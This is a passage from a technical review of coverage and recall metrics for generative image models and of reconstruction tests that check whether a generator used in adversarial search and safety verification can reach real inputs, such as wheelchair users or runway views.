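When real and generated images come from the same distribution, the expected Coverage score is 0.969 at the recommended settings of k = 5 and 10,000 images of each kind. This expected value doesn't depend on the type of data or the number of features. There is no formula for the expected k-NN recall. In a test with two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian distribution, k-NN recall was only 0.67, while the Coverage score was 0.97.

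How a tester should read the score therefore depends on k and the sample sizes. In the six-point example, with k = 1 and four generated points, a perfect generator would average 1 − 5/9, or about 0.44. The example's score of 3/6 is slightly above that, so it illustrates how the balls work but isn't a low score.

The same argument gives the expected score for a kind of image that the generator makes too rarely. If the generator makes it at r times the real rate, each nearby point is real with probability 1/(1 + r), so the expected score is 1 − 1/(1 + r)^k. For k = 5, the expected scores are as follows.

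| Generated rate as a share of the real rate | Expected Coverage score for that kind |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.97 |
| One half | 0.87 |
| One fifth | 0.60 |
| One tenth | 0.38 |
| One hundredth | 0.05 |
| Never | 0 |

*A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (Fox, Swarup and Adiga, 2024) similarly shows that the score estimates how much of the real data lies where the generator's density is at least a fixed fraction of the real density. When the real and generated samples are the same size, that fraction is about 1/k.

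The Coverage score therefore measures something different from P(supp(Q)). A generator that produces images of wheelchairs at a hundredth of the real rate scores almost as badly on them as one that never produces them, but a search through latent space could find a wheelchair only with the first generator. A low Coverage score for some kind of image is a good reason to investigate, but showing that the generator can't make that kind of image requires a different test.

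Fox and colleagues also distinguish mode dropping from mode shrinkage, in which a generator makes every kind of image but keeps repeating an average example of each. Their metric measures the two faults separately, whereas k-NN recall and the Coverage score combine them. Both faults can hide failures. For example, a search among near-identical pedestrians may miss the unusual one that the detector gets wrong.

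### Typical and atypical images

Outlier images can distort k-NN recall because they count as much as typical ones. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, address this by excluding the least typical images, a few at a time. They define the α-support of a distribution as the smallest region that holds a share α of its probability. α-precision is the share of generated samples that fall in the α-support of the real data. β-recall is the share of real samples that fall in the β-support of the generator.

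With β = 0.9, for example, β-recall ignores the least typical 10% of the generator's output and measures how much of the real data the rest covers. At β = 1 it is ordinary recall. A tester calculates it for every β from 0 to 1, and for a perfect generator it equals β at every value. To estimate it, Alaa and colleagues train a network that packs the real data into a sphere. They treat the generated samples nearest to the centre of the generated data as the most typical, then check whether each real sample has one of them nearby, much as the Coverage score does.

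Alaa and colleagues tested β-recall on handwritten digits by gradually replacing generated digits from 1 to 9 with zeros. β-recall, summarised over all values of β, fell steadily, but ordinary recall didn't fall until the other digits had disappeared completely. They count this as a weakness of ordinary recall, and it is one if the aim is to produce a representative dataset. It matters less for an adversarial search, which can still reach a digit that the generator rarely makes. A tester could therefore use β-recall to see how much of the generator's coverage depends on atypical outputs, but a low value at a small β isn't evidence that the search will miss anything.

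Researchers still use these measures, especially for tables of data such as medical records, and *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) reports both. Others have proposed new versions of the Coverage score, including one in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025).

### The choice of feature extractor

All these scores depend on distances between images, but raw pixel distances are misleading. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values, though a person would see no difference. Researchers therefore measure distances between the features that a trained network, the feature extractor, computes from each image. If the extractor gives two kinds of image nearly the same features, a generator can fail to produce one of them and the score will hardly change.

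Inception-V3, the network usually used to compute FID, learned its features by classifying photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which don't include "person" or "face". *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) found that the parts of a generated portrait that affect FID most are usually outside the face, on objects that ImageNet has classes for, such as seat belts and bow ties.

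In another experiment from the same paper, researchers selected generated portraits so that Inception assigned them to ImageNet classes in the same proportions as real portraits. This lowered FID from 5.30 to 4.70. When they calculated the distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, instead of Inception, it fell by only 0.7%. The selection made the ImageNet classes match more closely but didn't clearly improve the images.

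To find a better extractor, Stein and colleagues generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models and asked more than 1,000 people to tell generated images from real ones. Outside CIFAR-10, none of the common scores based on Inception agreed well with these judgements. Scores based on DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million images without labels, agreed much better. The researchers also mapped which parts of an image influenced the distance, and found that it usually depended on the whole scene with DINOv2 but mainly on a single object with Inception.

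The human experiment tested how realistic the generated images were, but not whether anything was missing from the set. It is therefore strong evidence for using DINOv2 to judge image quality, but weaker evidence that DINOv2 would distinguish a wheelchair user from a person on foot.

With DINOv2 features, k = 5 and 10,000 images, Stein and colleagues obtained these scores on ImageNet.

| Images | k-NN recall | Coverage score |
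|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| DiT-XL/2, guidance weight 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| DiT-XL/2, guidance weight 4 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Real validation images | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The lightly guided diffusion model covered more of the data than either GAN on both scores. As with ADM, stronger guidance lowered recall but barely changed the Coverage score, which rose by 0.01. Coverage probably didn't fall, even though guidance removes atypical images, because an atypical real image has few close neighbours and therefore gets a large ball, which a fairly ordinary generated image can fall into. If the real points were 0, 1, 2 and 10, with k = 1, the ball around 10 would reach to 2, and a generator that made only the number 2 would cover the point at 10.

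The choice of extractor can change a score more than the choice of generator does. Naeem and colleagues used spectrograms to score a GAN that generates recordings of spoken digits. With features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs, k-NN recall was 0.029 and Coverage was 0.020. With a smaller set of features from an untrained, randomly weighted network of the same type, recall was 0.572 and Coverage was 0.653. Naeem and colleagues consider the higher figures more sensible because the generated recordings did include a variety of digits. The choice of extractor, in addition to guidance, may therefore help explain why published recall figures for DiT-XL/2 disagree.

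A tester whose data look nothing like ImageNet can train an extractor on that data. Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues (2024) do this in *Establishing a Unified Evaluation Framework for Human Motion Generation*, where each sample is a moving skeleton. They train a classifier to recognise the actions in real recordings, remove its last layer and use the rest as the extractor. They also split the real recordings randomly in half and score one half against the other, which gives a realistic target for a generator. This is especially useful for k-NN recall, which has no formula for a perfect score.

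An extractor trained in this way learns the distinctions that its training task rewards. If a driving dataset labels everyone as a pedestrian, training on those labels does little to make a network represent wheelchair users differently from people on foot. A generator could then omit wheelchair users and still score well, because the extractor would place real wheelchair users close to generated people on foot.

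## When a high coverage score is misleading

A generator can get a high coverage score without covering the data, even if the feature extractor separates every kind of image, because of how the score counts images. Researchers have found such cases by scoring artificial data for which they knew the correct score, and by removing images from a set and checking how the score changed.

### Tests with known answers

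*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) turns each of the failures reported in earlier papers into a small experiment. It tests six diversity scores, which measure how much of the real data a generator covers, and the six fidelity scores that accompany them. It includes only scores that give a single number and run in reasonable time, which excludes the precision-recall curves of Sajjadi and colleagues.

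The experiments compare simple distributions, such as two Gaussians that move apart or a mixture that loses nine of its ten modes. There are 15 set-ups, most with more than one pass criterion, which gives 30 results for each score. Some criteria concern direction, so a score that should rise during an experiment, for example, must end at least 0.2 higher than it began. Others concern the score's value, which must usually be within 0.05 of the correct one when that is 0 or 1. A score passes only if it meets the criterion in every version of the experiment, which often means in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions.

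| Diversity score | How it differs from the others | Checks failed, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN recall | Balls around generated points | 21 |
| Coverage score | Balls around real points | 17 |
| β-recall, summarised over all β | Leaves out atypical outputs by degrees | 21 |
| Recall Cover | Needs several generated points in a ball, not just one | 17 |
| Symmetric recall | The lower of k-NN recall and the Coverage score | 21 |
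| Probabilistic recall | Gives partial credit that shrinks with distance | 20 |

All six scores failed nine of the 30 checks. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the scores can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, although some can help show which of two generators is better.

They answer three objections. The first is that artificial data are unrealistic. They reply that simple data isolate one property at a time, and that a score that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complicated data. The second is that some of the checks may be irrelevant or badly designed. They accept this, but point out that every score failed far more than one check. The third is that a score can be useful without being perfect. They agree, but say that users still need to know where it goes wrong.

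The objection that some checks are irrelevant is partly right for adversarial testing. In one check, the real and generated points fill two cubes that share 20% of their volume, so recall should be 0.2, and none of the scores came close. But in 64 dimensions, two such cubes are offset by only 2.5% of a side in each direction, a total distance of about 0.2 sides. That is roughly a tenth of the usual distance between neighbouring points in a sample of 1,000, so a tester who accepts close matches could reasonably call the real points covered. k-NN recall also failed a check in which nine modes become steadily rarer before they disappear, but a search could still reach those modes until they disappeared.

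Some results also fall close to the pass mark. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* describes a rerun of the checks with the original code, in which seven results changed because the code draws different random numbers in each session. Clipped Coverage, the paper's proposed score, failed 16 of the 30 checks. The paper disputes four of those failures, which would leave 12. Two of the disputed failures had scores of 0.947 and 0.941, against a pass mark of 0.95.

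### Recall can rise as images disappear

In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) compared 500 real brain scans, each from a different patient, with 500 scans from a diffusion model. They calculated k-NN recall and a version of the Coverage score from the features at each of the twelve layers of RadioDINO, a network trained on radiology images. Then they removed generated scans in stages until only 20% were left.

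k-NN recall rose at all twelve layers, while the Coverage score fell. At the fourth layer, recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308 and Coverage fell from 0.384 to 0.152.

Recall rises because the size of each ball depends on how close the other generated images are. When images disappear, the remaining ones are further apart, so their balls grow and may include real images that were outside. Suppose k = 1, with generated points at 0, 1, 5 and 6 and real points at 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Every ball has a radius of 1 and contains no real points, so recall is 0. If the points at 1 and 6 disappear, the remaining two balls have a radius of 5 and contain every real point, so recall is 100%.

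The Coverage score avoids this because its balls depend only on the real images, so removing a generated image can lower the score but never raise it.

Removing images makes the balls larger but also leaves fewer of them, and these effects roughly cancel if the generated images are spread like the real ones. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) used real ImageNet photographs in place of a generator's output and found a recall of 0.52 with 10,000 photographs and 0.50 with 50,000. The brain scans probably behaved differently because most of the generated ones lay slightly away from the real ones, too far for small balls to reach.

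Nishankar and colleagues removed scans at random, which thins out every kind of scan equally, although they call the experiment mode dropping. The diffusion model did not change, so a search could still reach the same outputs. The experiment therefore shows that both scores depend on the number of images, and that k-NN recall can change in the wrong direction.

When Vashist and colleagues removed whole classes of photographs, recall fell from 0.711 with all 1,000 ImageNet classes to 0.362 with only 100. But a set that lacks nine-tenths of the classes should have a recall of about 0.1, so the score was still more than three times too high. In a related test, they kept every class but cut the combined share of 900 of them from 90% of the images to 10%. Recall rose slightly, to 0.740.

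The brain-scan paper also has an error in its abstract, which says that a held-out set of real scans covered only 38% of the real distribution. In the results, the diffusion model covered 38% and the held-out real scans covered 97.0%. The results must be right, because 97.0% is almost exactly the expected score for two samples from the same distribution at the setting used (k = 5).

### When one generated image covers many real ones

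Drawing the balls around real images solves the problem of growing balls, but one generated image can still lie in many of them. Nishankar and colleagues replaced 50 of their 500 generated scans with nearly exact copies of real ones. This raised the number of real scans that counted as covered by 145, from 192 to 337. With 250 copies, the Coverage score was 0.982, higher than the score expected from a perfect generator.

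*CADMA* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which each generated image can count towards only one real image. The method works as follows.

1. Draw a ball around each real image, reaching to its k-th nearest real neighbour but no further than the average radius. The paper uses k = 70.
2. List every pair in which a generated image lies inside a real image's ball.
3. Choose as many pairs as possible without using any image twice. This is a standard problem called maximum bipartite matching, and an exact algorithm for it adds about 1% to the computing time.
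4. Divide the number of pairs by the number of real images. The result is the effective coverage.

The ordinary Coverage score, calculated with the same balls, then splits into two parts:

Coverage = effective coverage + dropping term.

The dropping term is the share of real images that have a generated image in their ball but no partner in the matching. A collapse term counts generated images that lie in a real image's ball but have no partner.

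Suppose there are ten real images, six of people on foot and four of wheelchair users, and each image's ball contains all the images of its own kind and none of the other. A generator makes nine images of people on foot and one of a wheelchair user. Every real image has a generated one in its ball, so the Coverage score is 10/10. One-to-one matching can pair only seven of the real images with generated ones, six of people on foot and one of a wheelchair user, so effective coverage is 7/10 and the dropping term is 3/10. With this matching, the 50 copied brain scans could have raised the count by at most 50.

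Now suppose the generator makes ten people on foot and no wheelchair users. The Coverage score and effective coverage are both 6/10, so the dropping term is zero. *CADMA* uses "mode dropping" to mean making too few images of a kind the generator still makes. When a mode disappears completely, the dropping term falls, and the loss shows up only as lower coverage. A tester who looked only at the dropping term would therefore miss the absent modes, which no search can reach.

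The paper compares nine scores in experiments that move images out of some modes or replace them with unrelated images. In each case, a correct score would fall in a straight line as the share of images removed grows. The table gives the average distance from that line for four of the scores.

| Score | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| k-NN recall | 0.213 |
| Coverage score | 0.209 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.035 |
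| CADMA's effective coverage | 0.027 |

The newer scores differ greatly from the older ones, but CADMA's lead over Clipped Coverage is small and reverses in one of the four experiments. The straight line measures whether the generator makes each kind of image in the right proportion, but a search could still reach all the shrinking modes halfway through. The table is therefore good evidence that CADMA measures balance well, but weak evidence that it measures what a search can reach.

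CADMA may be most useful to a tester for sorting individual images. When the researchers applied it to 25,000 small images from StyleGAN-XL, the real images with no generated neighbour included old-style aircraft and roosters. The generator did make some other kinds of image, such as ostrich-like birds, but too rarely. A search might well find an ostrich-like bird, but the roosters need a closer check.

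### Can a score detect a rare missing kind?

Clipped Coverage also starts from balls around real images. It counts the generated images in each ball, gives full credit for k or more and partial credit for fewer, and averages the credit over the real images. It then corrects the score so that 0.8 means the generator covers the data as well as a set in which 80% of the images are good and 20% are useless. A GAN trained on chest X-rays scored 0.03.

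The researchers tested the score on a rare kind of image that the generator never makes. The real and generated sets each contained 20,000 photographs from eight CIFAR-10 classes, and the researchers gradually added up to 2,500 truck photographs to the real set only. The score fell as they added trucks, and they report that it responded even when trucks made up "only 0.00125% of the real set". That figure can't be right, because 0.00125% of 20,000 images is a quarter of an image. The printed percentages are probably a hundred times too small, which would make the smallest group 0.125%, or 25 trucks.

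The score's response to 25 trucks is impressive, but a tester couldn't use it in practice. The experiment compares the same data with and without the trucks, so even a tiny fall is visible. A tester with a new generator has only one score and doesn't know what it would have been without the gap. In the paper's measurements, the score has a standard deviation of just under 0.01 with 50,000 images. A missing kind that makes up 1% of the data lowers the score by about 0.01, which is about the same size as the noise. For a kind that makes up 0.125%, it would take about ten million images to reduce the noise to half the size of the effect.

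The score can also rise when a generator's range gets narrower. With a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, mild truncation raised Clipped Coverage, and only stronger truncation lowered it. Under mild truncation, common kinds of bedroom that had been thinly covered became fully covered, which outweighed any losses elsewhere. A tester who chose the latent limits that maximised this score would therefore shrink the search set while believing coverage had improved.

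### Measuring distances instead of counting

Vashist and colleagues argue that the balls themselves are the problem, because a generated image counts the same at the edge of a ball as at its centre. They illustrate this with five real points at the corners of a pentagon. One generated point lies in the middle, and the other five are the corners of a slightly larger pentagon, turned so that they fall between the real points. No generated point coincides with a real one, but with k = 1, precision, k-NN recall and the Coverage score are all 1. The Fréchet distance, on which FID is based, is 0, which is also a perfect score.

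They propose measuring the distance from each real image to the nearest generated one and taking the average:

Chamfer-Coverage = (1/N) Σ_i min_j ‖x_i − g_j‖.

A lower Chamfer-Coverage distance is better. For the pentagons, it is about 0.66, over half the distance between neighbouring real points. In the experiment that removed 900 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it rose from 10.09 to 12.99. It also separates generators with nearly equal FIDs. StyleGAN-XL and the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 have FIDs of 2.09 and 1.92, but their Chamfer-Coverage distances are 62.6 and 53.9. These two distances are on a different scale because they use DINOv2 features.

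A perfect generator's Coverage score should rise with k, following 1 − 1/2^k, so the rise is not in itself a fault, although the paper also criticises the older scores for changing too much with k. One fast generator, iMF-XL/2, scored 0.50 at k = 1, 0.88 at k = 3 and 0.97 at k = 5. These are the values predicted for a perfect generator, so Coverage couldn't distinguish the two. Chamfer-Coverage hardly could either when calculated from the same Inception features. It was 10.65 for the generator and, in a separate experiment, 10.57 for real photographs. Changing how the score is calculated doesn't help much if the feature extractor has already discarded the difference between generated and real images.

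The new measure, for which lower is better, has no fixed value that marks a good generator, and it improves when the tester draws more images. With real photographs in place of generated ones, it fell from 10.57 to 9.56 as the sample grew from 10,000 to 50,000 images. It is also an average, so a rare gap barely affects it.

This measure is useful to a tester because it starts from each real image's distance to the generated set. The Lipschitz bound on the worst-case loss depends on the real input furthest from that set, and these distances identify it. They don't give the value of the bound, because they are measured between an extractor's features, and the system under test may react strongly to a change that hardly affects those features.

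### What a perfect score would leave open

A generator could get the best possible score on all of these measures and still generate no wheelchair users, for reasons that no improvement in the counting would fix.

If 1% of the real images show wheelchair users and the generator covers none of those images but matches the rest, its expected Coverage score with k = 5 is 0.99 × 0.969, or about 0.96. Stein and colleagues got 0.96 for real ImageNet photographs. A generator with this gap would therefore score about the same overall as real data.

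The extractor may also miss the difference. Räisä and colleagues included a check in which real and generated data differ completely in one dimension and are identical in many others. All six diversity scores failed it because the matching dimensions outweighed the one that differed. A wheelchair could be missed in the same way if it affects only a few of an extractor's features.

Training a feature extractor on relevant images can help. When Nishankar and colleagues used distances in feature space to separate real brain scans from generated ones, RadioDINO, which was trained on radiology images, ranked a real scan and a generated one correctly 82% of the time, compared with 58% for CLIP, 56% for Inception and 50% for guessing. The researchers also added noise either to a tumour or to a healthy region of the same shape and size. With RadioDINO, strong noise changed the distance 1.4 to 1.8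 times as much in the tumour as in healthy tissue, while with Inception the two changes were nearly equal. But the RadioDINO measure didn't register weaker noise at all, and when the researchers blanked out the whole region, the distance didn't change much more for tumours than for healthy tissue with any extractor. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish whether the measure would detect missing tumours. They also cite a study in which other networks trained on the same radiology images agreed less well with experts than ImageNet networks did.

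A tester can check whether an extractor distinguishes wheelchair users from other people by removing every wheelchair user from a set of real photographs and scoring the rest as if a generator had made them. If the coverage of real wheelchair users stays high, the extractor can't reveal when any generator fails to produce them.

Finally, every score compares the generator with a finite reference set. A kind of input that occurs once in 10,000 images has a 37% chance of being absent from a random reference set of 10,000, and a 95% chance of being absent from one of 500. If the generator doesn't produce that kind either, the score doesn't fall. This is likely when the generator's training images and the reference images come from the same dataset, since any group missing from that dataset is missing from both.

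A reference set can also contain many images but little variety. Neighbouring slices of one brain scan look almost the same, so Nishankar and colleagues took one slice from each patient. When they instead took files in filename order, the scans came from different hospitals, and their test found a difference between two sets of real scans. Likewise, 10,000 video frames from ten car drives are far less varied than 10,000 frames that each come from a separate drive.

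### Coverage by subgroup and for the worst-covered images

An overall score is an average, so a tester also needs a separate coverage score for each subgroup that might fail differently. In the 1% example, a reference set of 10,000 images contains about 100 wheelchair users. Their coverage score falls from 0.97 to 0, while the overall score barely changes.

This works only if the reference set contains enough examples of the subgroup. If the set has only five wheelchair users and k = 5, each of their balls must extend to at least one person on foot, and a generated person on foot may then fall inside it. Those wheelchair users would count as covered even if the generator had never produced an image of one. The rarest groups are therefore the most likely to get falsely high scores. To avoid this, a tester can collect more photographs of the group, for instance from PMMA, a dataset that labels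 wheelchairs and walkers, and set the size of the balls using those photographs alone.

Subgroup scores also require someone to think of the subgroup. To find gaps nobody thought to check, a tester can rank the real images by their distance from the nearest generated one and inspect the farthest. Vashist and colleagues do this for four generators and average the distances, which picks out real photographs that all four represent poorly. They break down fidelity by class but not coverage, although they could use the same distances to do so.

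Some images fall at the bottom of such a ranking because they are unlike any others, real or generated. A tester can identify these by also measuring the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in a second set of real photographs. If a photograph has close real neighbours but no close generated ones, the generator probably omits, or nearly omits, a kind of real image.

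## Checking whether the search can reach real inputs

A coverage score compares real images with a sample of generated ones, but an adversarial search may be able to reach a different set of images. A tester can check that set directly with a reconstruction test, by taking real inputs and looking for the closest output to each that the search could reach.

### How the test works

Let G be the generator, Z the region of latent vectors that the search may use, and d a measure of distance between images. For each held-out real input x, meaning one that the developers kept out of training, the tester calculates

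D(x) = min{d(G(z), x) : z in Z}.

The tester fixes a tolerance ε beforehand and counts a real input x as reachable if D(x) is at most ε. The share of real inputs with a larger D(x) estimates the missing mass. These inputs should be held out from the generator's training, because a generator may reproduce its training images better than new ones.

Suppose a generator produces a wheelchair user once in 10,000 images. A sample of 10,000 may well contain none, and wheelchair users would then count as missing in a coverage score calculated from that sample. A reconstruction test can find this rare output because it starts from a photograph of a wheelchair user and adjusts the latent vector to match it. Now suppose the generator often produces wheelchair users, but only from latent vectors outside Z. They would count as covered in a score based on unrestricted samples, although the search can't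 produce them. The reconstruction test would give a large distance.

Testers usually look for the minimum with gradient descent, which can stop too early or settle in a local minimum. Any output it finds gives an upper limit on D(x), so a close match proves that the search set contains a close match. A poor match may only mean that the optimiser failed, so the test can understate what the search can reach. Testers can check how often the optimiser fails by reconstructing the generator's own images, for which D(x) is zero, as Bau and colleagues did with their church and bedroom GANs.

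For a small generator, a neural network verifier can determine whether a closer output exists. It splits Z into boxes and calculates a lower limit on the distance between the real input and any output from each box. It discards every box whose lower limit is no smaller than the best distance found so far, splits the others and repeats until the upper and lower limits nearly meet. If the distance is still large, the generator can't produce a close match. The number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of latent dimensions, so this is practical only for small networks with few latent dimensions.

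The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of optimiser. Suppose a wheelchair fills 1% of a photograph, and the reconstruction replaces it with empty road, changing each of those pixels by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean squared error over the whole image is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which could easily pass for a good match. A tester who uses pixel distances should therefore look at the worst reconstructions and check whether the system under test responds to each reconstruction as it does to the original.

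### Image changes learned from examples

Wong and Kolter tested generators that alter a given image, for instance by adding fog. They trained each generator on pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x. The trained generator g takes x and a latent vector z, and the set of altered images that a search may visit is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ρ}.

This set has the necessary subset property for a pair (x, x̃), with approximation error at most δ, if it contains an image x′ with d(x′, x̃) < δ. Checking the property means minimising d(g(z, x), x̃) over the permitted latent vectors z. This is a reconstruction test in which g also receives the original image x.

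The researchers used two methods to find the latent vector. The faster one takes the encoder's guess and moves it inside the radius ρ if necessary. The slower one starts from that guess and takes 50 steps of gradient descent. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel, averaged over test pairs, and the error for latent vectors drawn at random.

| Images | Encoder's guess | After descent | Random draw |
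|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, rotated, resized and moved | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Small photographs with blur, weather and digital corruptions | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.029 |
| Scenes under different lighting, 125 × 187 pixels | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| The same scenes at 500 × 750 pixels | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.048 |

For their three main settings, Wong and Kolter report approximation errors of 0.11, 0.005 and 0.006. Relying on the encoder alone would have overstated the error by a factor of nearly three for digits and nearly seven for the large lighting images. For the corrupted photographs, though, descent ended slightly further away than it began, probably because its steps have a fixed length and can overshoot.

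These errors are averages, so they can't be used as the ε in the Lipschitz bound on the worst case, which depends on the worst-matched real input. They are also large enough that important details could be missing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average error of 0.005 for corrupted photographs is twice the error from deleting the wheelchair in the example above.

#### What the theorem guarantees

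Wong and Kolter also prove that a well-trained conditional VAE has the necessary subset property. A conditional VAE has an encoder that sees both images in a pair, and a "prior" network that sees only the original. Each outputs a normal distribution over latent vectors. The theorem makes these assumptions about a pair:

- The encoder, prior and decoder distributions are all normal, with no correlation between coordinates, and the decoder's standard deviation is 1 for every pixel.
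- When the decoder receives latent vectors drawn from the encoder's distribution, the squared distance between its output and x̃ averages at most E.
- In each latent dimension i, the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the prior's is at most K_i/2.

Let r be the radius of a ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution. The theorem then says that some latent vector z satisfies

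‖g(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ E/(1 − α),

and lies within B·r + √(ΣK_i) of the prior's centre, measured in the prior's standard deviations. B is at least 1 and depends on the largest K_i.

The proof considers a ball holding 95% of the probability in the encoder's distribution. If every latent vector in the ball gave a squared error above E/0.95, the average over the whole distribution would exceed E, so at least one vector must give an error of E/0.95 or less. The limits on the KL divergence then bound how far this vector can lie from the centre of the prior, where the search is centred.

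Suppose, for illustration, that the model has ten latent dimensions, with E = 4, α = 0.05 and every K_i equal to 0.5. The theorem then guarantees that some output lies within a squared distance of 4.2 from the altered image, which is hardly worse than the average. But the search may have to extend to a latent radius of about 8.8 to find it. The usual search region, a ball holding 95% of the prior, has a radius of only 4.3, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a match there, although a good one may still exist.

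Wong and Kolter set the radius by encoding a validation set and taking the distance of the farthest example, which was 28 for the corrupted photographs. They argue that a perturbation set that is too large is usually better than one that is too small when the aim is to resist attacks. They also tested classifiers at smaller radii, where the choice of radius determines which failures a search can find, because the encoder places each type of corruption in its own range of distances. They report that a radius of 5 leaves out fog, frost and snow but contains all the motion blur. Their best classifier kept 66.1% accuracy under attack at a radius of 3.9, so that figure is only weak evidence of its accuracy in fog.

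#### Changes that were not in the training pairs

The theorem shows that a small training loss on a pair implies a close match for that pair. It does not imply that the loss will be small for kinds of change absent from the training data. Wong and Kolter measured their errors on new photographs, but with the same 12 types of corruption as in training: four blurs, three kinds of weather and five digital effects. Their low error is good evidence that the generator can apply the corruptions it was trained on to new photographs.

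They also set aside Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation, three types of corruption that the generator never trained on. A classifier trained on the generator's worst cases labelled 89.9% of these images correctly, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training. But they report no approximation error for the three types, so it's unclear whether the generator can produce spatter or whether training on other corruptions helped the classifier cope with it. Testing how well the generator reconstructs the spattered images would help tell these explanations apart.

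### The taxiing aircraft

Katz and colleagues combined a reconstruction test with a safety proof in their study of an aircraft steering itself along a runway. The images came from a camera on the aircraft's right wing in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. They cropped each image, converted it to greyscale and shrank it to 8 × 16 pixels, and the controller receives only this smaller image. In the 10,000 training images, the aircraft was up to 11 metres to either side of the centreline and pointed up to 30 degrees away from it.

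Besides the aircraft's position and heading, the generator takes two latent numbers meant to account for whatever else changes as the aircraft moves along the runway, mainly whether a centreline dash is in view. Each number ranged from −1 to 1 in training, but the generator often produced faulty images near the edges of that range, so Katz and colleagues kept only the values between −0.8 and 0.8 for the proof. This removed 36% of the latent space, but they found no significant loss on their recall measure.

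Verification tools work best on simple networks, so the researchers replaced their original GAN with a smaller network of four hidden layers. They trained one version to copy the original GAN's images, with some feedback from the discriminator, and another using only the discriminator, as in standard GAN training.

The proof works as follows.

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into a grid of 128 × 128, or 16,384, cells. Each is about 17 centimetres wide and covers about half a degree.
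2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller could choose, for any position and heading in the cell and any permitted latent numbers.
3. Work out every cell that the aircraft could occupy one time step later.
4. Follow these links from cell to cell. If no path from a cell leads off the runway, the aircraft is safe when it starts there.

The proof covers every starting position on the runway, provided the aircraft points reasonably straight. It is inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards, since it probably has no time to turn. Katz and colleagues also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

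To measure recall, they used the verifier to find the closest image the generator could make to each training image. They plotted the distribution of these distances instead of choosing one tolerance, so the recall at any tolerance is the share of training images with a smaller distance. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning a single pixel from white to black, although most of the errors were spread thinly over the image.

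The version that copied the original GAN had consistently smaller distances. Its worst match drew the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The version trained against the discriminator had collapsed and seemed to draw only the gaps between the centreline's dashes. Its worst match left out large parts of a dash.

The researchers ran the proof only on the better version. A proof on the collapsed version would have covered hardly any views of a dash, even though the controller sees dashes all along the runway. This could have clearly demonstrated a valid proof giving false assurance, but the controller might have steered safely past the dashes anyway. The study does show that a reconstruction test can expose a collapsed generator before anyone relies on a proof about it.

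The test has two weaknesses as evidence about the real runway. It used training images, so it may overstate how well the generator matches new ones. The proof also covers only the generated images, with no margin for the distances the test found, so a slightly different edge line could in principle produce a different steering angle. Katz and colleagues partly address this by comparing the controller's behaviour on simulator images and generated ones. The controller's errors in estimating position looked similar on both, and so did its paths from nine starting points.

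*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* reuses this generator, with the same tiny images and latent limits, and extends the proof from a controller that acts once a second to one that acts continuously. The new proof models the steering more faithfully, but it still doesn't cover any view of the runway that the generator can't produce.

### Assuming that every real image has a close match

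A proof can allow for imperfect images by including a margin around each one. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, do this for controllers that keep an aircraft or a car in its lane. Let h(s, ω) be the real camera image when the vehicle is in state s and the surroundings are ω, which includes the light and the road surface. Let g(s, z) be the generated image. They assume that

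sup over s and ω, of the inf over z, of ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

In other words, every image the camera could deliver lies within ε of some generated image for the same state. At each step, the proof considers every image within ε of a generated one. These always include the real image, so the vehicle's real path stays inside the calculated region. The argument is sound, and it includes the margin missing from the aircraft proof. However, a large ε makes the proof harder, because the controller has to steer safely for many images that no camera would produce.

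Ma and colleagues say their assumption is much weaker than assuming a perfect generator, and that in practice it amounts to having enough training data and a rich enough model. They don't report a measured ε for any of their three test settings. In one setting, a model car drove through a miniature city, and they adapted the generator to that city with 400 hand-labelled photographs. With so few examples, a reconstruction test on further photographs would have been especially useful.

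Their guarantee also includes a statistical step, which could give the impression that they have tested the images. They verify the controller from N randomly chosen starting states. If a share v passes, then with confidence 1 − δ the controller is safe from at least

v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

of all starting states, weighted by how often they occur. They used 2,000 states, so a perfect result would give at least 97% safety with 95% confidence. This accounts for starting states that they didn't happen to sample. The closeness of the images remains an assumption, and verifying more starting states does nothing to test it.

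Another approach doesn't learn the images, so there is no training set from which a kind of image could be missing. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) describe the link between the vehicle's state and its camera image with explicit geometric transformations, and calculate bounds on the result. Their proof doesn't cover any change in appearance that the chosen transformations don't describe.

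### Surrogates with one image per state

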